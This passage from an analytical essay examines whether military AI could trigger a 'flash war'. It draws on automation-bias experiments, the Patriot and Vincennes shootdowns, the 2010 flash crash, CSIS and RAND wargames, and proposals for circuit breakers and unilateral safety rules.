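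The law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky ran what appears to be the same research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that the assumption that officers will approve a machine's targets without checking them risks becoming conventional wisdom because legal scholars have repeated it so often, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

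It is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 70 percent of the strikes that analysts recommend and 60 percent of those that software recommends, and in both cases approve bad strikes as often as good ones. They would be averse to the algorithm but would still approve 60 percent of its mistaken recommendations.

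Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap between human and machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* presents this as a benefit of "explainable AI", meaning software that shows the basis for its recommendations, and reports that people evaluated the advice more thoughtfully. According to other research that Kahn and colleagues cite, however, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best prompt users to verify the output independently.

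Reluctance to approve individual strikes may also do little to limit their total number. Shereshevsky contrasts an intelligence staff that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who refused half of the system's targets would still approve some 9,000. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every lawful target, and that AI removes this limit. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that AI could make a war more destructive even when there are no mistakes for a reviewer to catch.

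### What years of accuracy do to checking

Participants in the aircraft test spent only minutes with their adviser. A warning system might serve the same command for a decade, and a good record changes how people treat it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied.

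This can happen even when people aren't careless. Imagine a system that makes one assessment a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. An officer on a three-year posting will see about 1,100 assessments and probably one error. If a proper check takes an hour and an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 500 hours of work, each check prevents an average of half an hour's worth of harm, so the officer is right to skip it.

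When a crisis then begins, the system is wrong once in 100 assessments, and an uncaught error does harm worth 50,000 hours. The expected benefit of a check is now 500 times the time it takes, but the officer has learned over three years that checks find nothing. Also, nobody can see that the error rate has risen until somebody starts checking.

This is the mechanism that Scharre feared and that Price and colleagues compared to a driver following a map app. The review supports the direction of the effect but does not show how large it would be among officers who know that a crisis has begun. *Black Box Warfare* gives some reason to expect an opposing effect, since its participants became more wary of the machine as the potential harm grew. None of these experiments combines a long run of accurate warnings, which should increase trust, with the prospect of mass death, which should reduce it,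 so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

If people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail, armed forces could plant errors in training exercises. They would need to keep those exercises separate from the live system, because the false alarm of 1979 happened when a test scenario appeared on NORAD's working displays.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe. People also failed, and the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

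Participants in the aircraft test were free to ignore the adviser, but a crew trained to leave the system on its automatic settings has been told to trust it, so the case involves more than gullible operators. Kahn and colleagues recognize that their evidence doesn't cover this problem. If standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, and testing individuals for automation bias will not reveal it. They make a similar point about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, whose operators had only seconds to consider each target, according to early reports. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

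The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

| | People accept the machine's report | People reject the machine's report |
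|---|---|---|
| The machine reports a threat that does not exist | Mistaken use of force (Patriot, 2003) | No attack (Petrov, 1983) |
| The machine correctly reports no threat | No attack | Mistaken use of force (*Vincennes*, 1988) |

Distrust of machines therefore prevents mistaken attacks only when the machine raises the alarm. People who make the usual reply tend to think of Petrov, a calm officer whose computer gave a false alarm. On the *Vincennes*, by this account, the computer was right but the crew was frightened, so algorithm aversion would have made them more dangerous. It could also make leaders more dangerous in a crisis, if they dismissed an accurate, reassuring assessment because it came from software. Premise 5 fails only if people reject the machine's errors without also rejecting its correct reports, which takes more than general scepticism.

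### From identifying aircraft to deciding on war

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary adults by noting that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it limits what the experiment can show about presidents. A leader deciding whether to go to war has advisers, usually has more than ten seconds, and will be held responsible for the result.

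The bigger difference is that an aircraft has a correct identity, which participants in the easier rounds could confirm by looking. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because one feature was hidden and nobody could verify the answer. Judging whether a rival is bluffing is much more like those harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that reliance grows when answers are harder to check independently. The published rates may therefore understate automation bias in judgements of intent.

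The experiments are more relevant to the incidents that can start a crisis. A radar operator classifying an approaching aircraft faces almost the same task as the participants, and the *Vincennes* shows how much harm a wrong answer can do.

Crisis games are closer to the decisions that leaders make. In early 2023, researchers ran simulated crises between nuclear powers for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but not the quality of advice from the players' own systems, so the games did not test whether experienced people catch a machine's errors.

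A direct test of premise 5 would combine the two methods. Experienced officers would use a system for several weeks while it gave accurate assessments, then enter a simulated crisis in which it sometimes failed. It would raise some false alarms and miss some coming attacks, so the test would cover errors of omission as well as commission. Half the officers would have a second source of information, and a control group would have no machine. If officers without a second source still caught most of the errors, premise 5 would be hard to defend. If only those with a second source did, governments would know to preserve that source when a crisis leaves them short of time.

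## How errors could spread between opposing systems

An uncorrected machine error can still be harmless if the other side doesn't react to it. Premise 6 is that the other side will react, and that its reaction will then look like more evidence of a threat. No two armed forces' automated systems are known to have triggered each other in this way, so the evidence comes from wargames and from the stock market, where trading programs triggered each other in 2010.

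### The flash crash, step by step

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading. At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already falling on fears about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, 75,000 contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares.

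The company set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would aim to sell about 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, about 4,500. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company had used some manual trading and programs that took account of price, the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell.

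High-speed trading programs bought many of the first contracts. They normally hold contracts only briefly, so at about 2:41 they began to sell too. There were few other buyers, and the programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. All this trading counted as volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 percent in less than five minutes.

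At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. In slides presented later that month, the CFTC and SEC also dated the rebound from this pause.

Many individual shares still had almost no buyers, because trading firms' programs had stopped buying as a precaution. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. So pausing everyone at once helped, but firms made things worse by pausing separately.

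People still disagree about what caused the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls high-speed trading algorithms the primary drivers, although in the official account they amplified a fall that the mutual fund's program had set off. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) puts part of the blame on one person trading by hand. Investigators had months to study the exchanges' trading records, whereas a government trying to work out during a crisis why two military systems had clashed would have only its own side's records and perhaps a few minutes.

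### What carries over to armed forces

Every program in the crash followed a rule that made sense on its own. The mutual fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but its own selling had caused much of that volume. A warning system could make the same mistake by treating a rival's alert as a sign of hostile intent when its own side's actions had prompted the alert.

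War lacks most of what ended the crash. The traders had all accepted the exchange's rules, and the exchange could stop them all at once. Scharre observed that war has no referee. A commander can order only one side to cease fire, and may hesitate to do so first.

Financial losses are also easier to reverse than military ones. After the crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from their earlier values. Eckersley notes that financial systems can generally recover from cascading failures, which may not be true of systems that select targets or respond automatically to incoming missiles. Outsiders can also profit from stopping a market fall by buying at very low prices, but they have no similar financial incentive to intervene between two navies.

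Trading firms let their programs buy and sell all day without approval because that is how they make money. Armed forces, however, are much more reluctant to let programs attack on their own, so a military version of the crash is less likely. The crash is good evidence that sensible programs can combine to do great harm, but it doesn't show how often opposing armed forces would give their programs that much freedom.

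### When a precaution looks like preparation

In a military version of this loop, a system's false report leads its own side to raise its alert level. The rival raises its alert level in response, and the system treats that as confirmation of its original report.

Experienced officials may start such a loop knowingly. In CSIS's 2023 crisis simulations, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region. They recognized that the rival's automated warning system might mistake this for escalation, and some thought the rival would feel pressure to deploy its own forces, but they decided the information was worth the risk.

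Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose that each step can be given a size, and that each side answers the other's last step with one 0.8 times as large. After both have responded, the next step is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, times the size of the first. In general:

growth per exchange = one side's response × the other side's response

If the result is below 1, the steps shrink. If it is above 1, they grow.

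| How each side responds | Growth per exchange | Size of the steps after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.8 | 0.64 | 1% of the first |
| Both at 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the first |
| One at 1.1, the other at 0.8 | 0.88 | 28% of the first |

Speed doesn't determine whether an escalation loop grows or shrinks, only how quickly it does so. If governments take 12 hours over each exchange, ten exchanges take five days, and somebody will probably telephone the other side in that time. If software takes six seconds, ten exchanges take a minute. Speed is dangerous mainly because it leaves people no time to choose a weaker response.

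People have usually responded weakly enough to keep a crisis from growing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* observes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died after colliding with an American spy plane, which had to land on a Chinese island. China held the crew, but neither side fired. Supporting Premise 6 therefore requires a reason to think that automated systems would respond more strongly than people have.

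One possible reason errors spread is that a system may not take its own side's actions into account. Suppose a rival planning an attack raises its alert level 90 percent of the time, and a rival with no such plan does so in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. An alert is then 45 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. If the estimated chance of attack was 1 percent beforehand, an alert raises it to about 31 percent.

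But suppose the system's own side has just raised its alert level, and that a peaceful rival would copy the move 60 percent of the time. The rival's alert is then only 1.5 times as likely from a rival planning an attack as from a peaceful one, and the correct estimate of the chance of attack is about 1.5 percent. A system that ignored its own side's alert would overstate that chance roughly twentyfold.

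Developers could prevent this by including their own side's moves in the data. But armed forces often keep operations secret from their own analysts, so a warning system's data might omit the submarine patrol or cyber intrusion that alarmed the rival.

### Machine behaviour that is in neither side's data

Even complete records of both sides' past moves would mostly describe decisions by people. If 20 ships changed course within a few seconds of each other, an analyst who knew only human commanders would suspect a plan prepared days in advance. An automated fleet might do this as a routine response to a radar contact. Because the old records would contain nothing comparable, a system trained on them could mistake the course change for preparation to attack, and the rival's system could misread its response for the same reason.

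AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the problem is hard to fix in advance because governments will not reveal what their military AI can do. Opposing systems will therefore probably first meet in a live crisis, where the article argues miscalculation is almost certain.

"Almost certain" seems too strong, because armed forces watch each other's drones and ships every day and will collect some data on how these behave as more of them become automated. But the data can be incomplete or out of date, since a country can hide its wartime settings until a war starts, and a software update can change how a whole fleet behaves overnight.

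CSIS draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the rarity of war. Surveillance flights are far more common than wars, so a warning system trained on the record should rate an innocent explanation for a few extra flights as more likely. In the loop, the shortage of wars would make each side respond less strongly. This is a good reply when the rival does something familiar, but it is less reassuring about a manoeuvre that no fleet has performed before, because the record contains no innocent examples of that either.

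### Where decisions set the pace

Faster decisions matter only if deciding is the slow step. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a government gains little from a computer that recommends retaliation after one second rather than five minutes. A flash war therefore seems most plausible where weapons act faster than people can think.

Cyber operations fit this description best. According to an account of military AI from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, defenders against automated cyber or electronic attacks have to let machines react because waiting for a person would cause critical delays.

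Short-range defence also leaves little time to react. If a ship first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, the crew has 100 seconds if the missile flies at 250 metres per second, and 33 seconds if it flies three times as fast. A system that protects a tank from rockets has even less time. But these systems mostly destroy incoming weapons, which kills nobody unless they have misidentified an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The two drone swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario are more dangerous because each can destroy the other, and they are too close together for either to wait.

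For nuclear forces, waiting is often the better choice, because a country that can retaliate after any attack loses little by checking the warning first. Governments that doubt their ability to retaliate are less able to wait, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that they will be the most willing to accept risky automation. New weapons may also leave every country less time to decide. AI Frontiers describes hypersonic gliders that manoeuvre around sensors, and estimates that they could cut decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. In that case the weapon would still determine how much time a country has, and making its forces harder to find would help it more than deciding faster.

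Software's choice of weapon can also leave a rival less time to assess an attack. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear proliferation. The United States tries to hit a target in China with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then picks the next best option, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This cuts the time Chinese leaders have to judge whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds. The software worked as designed by choosing the quickest way to hit the target, but it had not been programmed to account for the value of those extra minutes to both sides.

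### How a cyber clash could reach nuclear forces

A flash war that stayed inside computer networks might do limited damage, but it could make a slower and much worse war more likely. Suppose two countries' programs attack each other's military networks, and one program accidentally disables part of the system that carries the other country's nuclear warnings or orders. That country cannot tell whether this was an accident or the start of a nuclear strike. The clash takes seconds, but leaders could misread it during the minutes or hours that follow.

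This mechanism doesn't depend on faster missiles, so the objection about weapon speed mostly doesn't apply. It does need military networks to be connected, or at least easy to confuse. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate decisions about nuclear weapons from decisions about conventional ones. Keating gives a physical example: Russia has fired its Oreshnik missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead, at Ukrainian cities with conventional payloads. China also has missiles that can carry either.

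The damage might also be deliberate. CSIS asked its players which part of the rival's military network they wanted to attack. Some worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's AI models with outdated information and make their advice worse. CSIS warns against blinding a nuclear-armed rival so thoroughly that the attack triggers a "dead hand", the name for a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons quickly and automatically.

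Leaders whose screens go blank would still have good reasons to wait, as officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But those officers had working sensors that contradicted the alarm. In a cyber clash, the attack that blanked the screens might also have disabled such sensors or made people distrust them.

### The CSIS crisis simulations

CSIS's simulations are among the few experiments on how a rival's AI affects people in a crisis. The 29 players advised Green, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange, was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that it told only one group how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces.

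In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military force. Purple then struck a naval base and an airfield in Orange, killing four Green advisers. In the third round, it attacked bases, satellites and early-warning radars in both countries. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, without telling the players, so that the crisis would get worse whatever they did.

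| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest signals chosen in round 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-range signals chosen in round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Response in round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |
| Nuclear risk that players saw | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The overall severity of responses did not differ significantly between the groups in the first round, but it did in the third. Players who did not understand Purple's AI responded more severely, and some said they were escalating to end the crisis. Players who understood it talked about sending signals to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and about leaving a way out.

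CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it, but its experiment can't support that conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the results can't be compared with a crisis in which neither side has it. With about 15 players in each group, a standard statistical test would detect only very large differences. Purple followed a script and could not misread Green's moves, so the loop that premise 6 describes could not occur. The third-round result is more useful because it suggests that ignorance about a rival's AI can make experienced people more aggressive, even when every machine works properly.

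### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, a US research institute, in which both sides could respond. China played against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia with many autonomous systems. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. A move-by-move account of the game from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that other factors also contributed.

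Early in the game, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched at first, but then its AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand the purpose of the blockade.

The blockade failed, so China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died up to that point. Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a massive missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

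This is very close to the loop in premise 6, since each side's response gave the other a reason for the next step. But the players had time to be puzzled by the blockade, and they decided for themselves to sink the submarine. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says the situation escalated because nobody understood why the machines behaved as they did and because players found it easy to attack something with no people on board.

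RAND concluded from its wargame that the safest combination was for people to make the decisions and machines to face the danger, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. China let machines make decisions while its people faced the danger. But Japan and the United States, the more cautious side, lost the initiative, and China declared victory. Armed forces that judge these arrangements by who won might copy the more dangerous one.

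Other experiments make uncrewed weapons look less dangerous. War on the Rocks describes wargames in which every group faced the same shootdown, except that some were told the aircraft had a pilot and others that it was a drone. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. This is compatible with RAND's game, because people may attack drones more readily and retaliate less when they lose one. The total risk depends on how often countries shoot down drones and how likely each incident is to escalate, and nobody has good estimates of either. If countries shot down drones four times as often as crewed aircraft, and each incident was half as likely to escalate, the total risk would double. If they shot down drones twice as often, and each incident was a quarter as likely to escalate, the risk would halve.

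### Limits on automatic response

Eckersley recommends keeping AI out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work until it is much more reliable. Armed forces already use AI well beyond those limits. A narrower limit would let machines destroy incoming weapons but require a person to approve any attack on the ship or base that launched them. Likewise, a cyber defence could block an intrusion by itself but not strike back without approval. Such limits keep the automatic part of each response small, which stops a loop from growing.

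Some evidence suggests that governments would accept limits on autonomous weapons in the most dangerous cases. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects senior US officials to restrict these weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, mostly to gathering intelligence or laying advanced mines, because of the risk of escalation. Keating took part in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which teams playing Chinese military leaders could switch on an AI system to defend their fleet. Every team insisted on approving each shot, but the game's designers had scripted a malfunction in which the system killed American personnel anyway. Although that malfunction was invented, a real approval requirement would also rely on software that can fail.

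A government might also want its rival to believe it has no such limits. Keating recounts a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade line around Cuba. The threat would be very believable because Kennedy would not have to decide to carry it out. But he would give up the chance to overlook an ambiguous incident, which leaders in a crisis usually want to keep.

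### Hotlines and agreed pauses

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline call that takes ten minutes to arrange is too slow to interrupt an exchange between programs, but it could stop leaders from misreading the result if the caller can explain it. In RAND's game, a Chinese official who telephoned about the one-ship blockade might have been unable to explain its purpose.

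The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants a military equivalent of the Chicago exchange's pause. Countries would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapon. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker that would temporarily stop or reduce offensive operations if the measure rose too quickly. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

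An aggressor could exploit a circuit breaker by staying just below the threshold that triggers it, or by seizing an island in the first hour and letting the pause protect its gains. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges the problem and accepts that defenders might suffer some short-term defeats, but a government that has just lost territory is unlikely to agree. Each side would also use its own sensors to calculate whether the threshold had been crossed, so one system might pause while the other kept firing. The proposal cites the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but compliance with a circuit breaker would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count chemical shells, while a country could remove a circuit breaker from its software in minutes and put it back before an inspection.

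A pause would also have to be long enough to be useful. Five seconds were enough in Chicago because computers could place new orders in that time. Two governments would need at least several minutes to find out what had happened, and waiting that long during a real attack could be very damaging.

### Rules that one side can adopt alone

Some safeguards may not require agreement between rivals. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports on a wargame that Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, organized with the Hoover Institution about uncrewed ships and aircraft in the South China Sea. Current rules for avoiding collisions either require precautions that an uncrewed ship can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, or cover only vessels with crews. The experts in the game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own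 uncrewed systems even if China refused to agree to such rules or agreed and then broke them.

Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing this, because it would probably program its vessels to behave that way anyway. The arithmetic of the loop supports his argument. When both sides respond at 1.1, their steps grow, but if one side alone reduces its response to 0.8, they shrink. One cautious side can therefore be enough to stop the escalation, as long as the other doesn't respond much more strongly. The same caution would be a weakness against a rival that had really decided to attack, so it suits collisions and warning shots better than a missile salvo.

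A country could also tell its rival something about how its systems behave. In CSIS's simulations, the players who understood Purple's AI showed more restraint, so Purple would have benefited if more of them had understood it. Governments will not publish the details, because an enemy who knows exactly what triggers a response can avoid triggering it. But a navy could announce that its uncrewed ships always turn away from an approaching vessel and never fire first, and its rivals could check that claim at sea long before a crisis.
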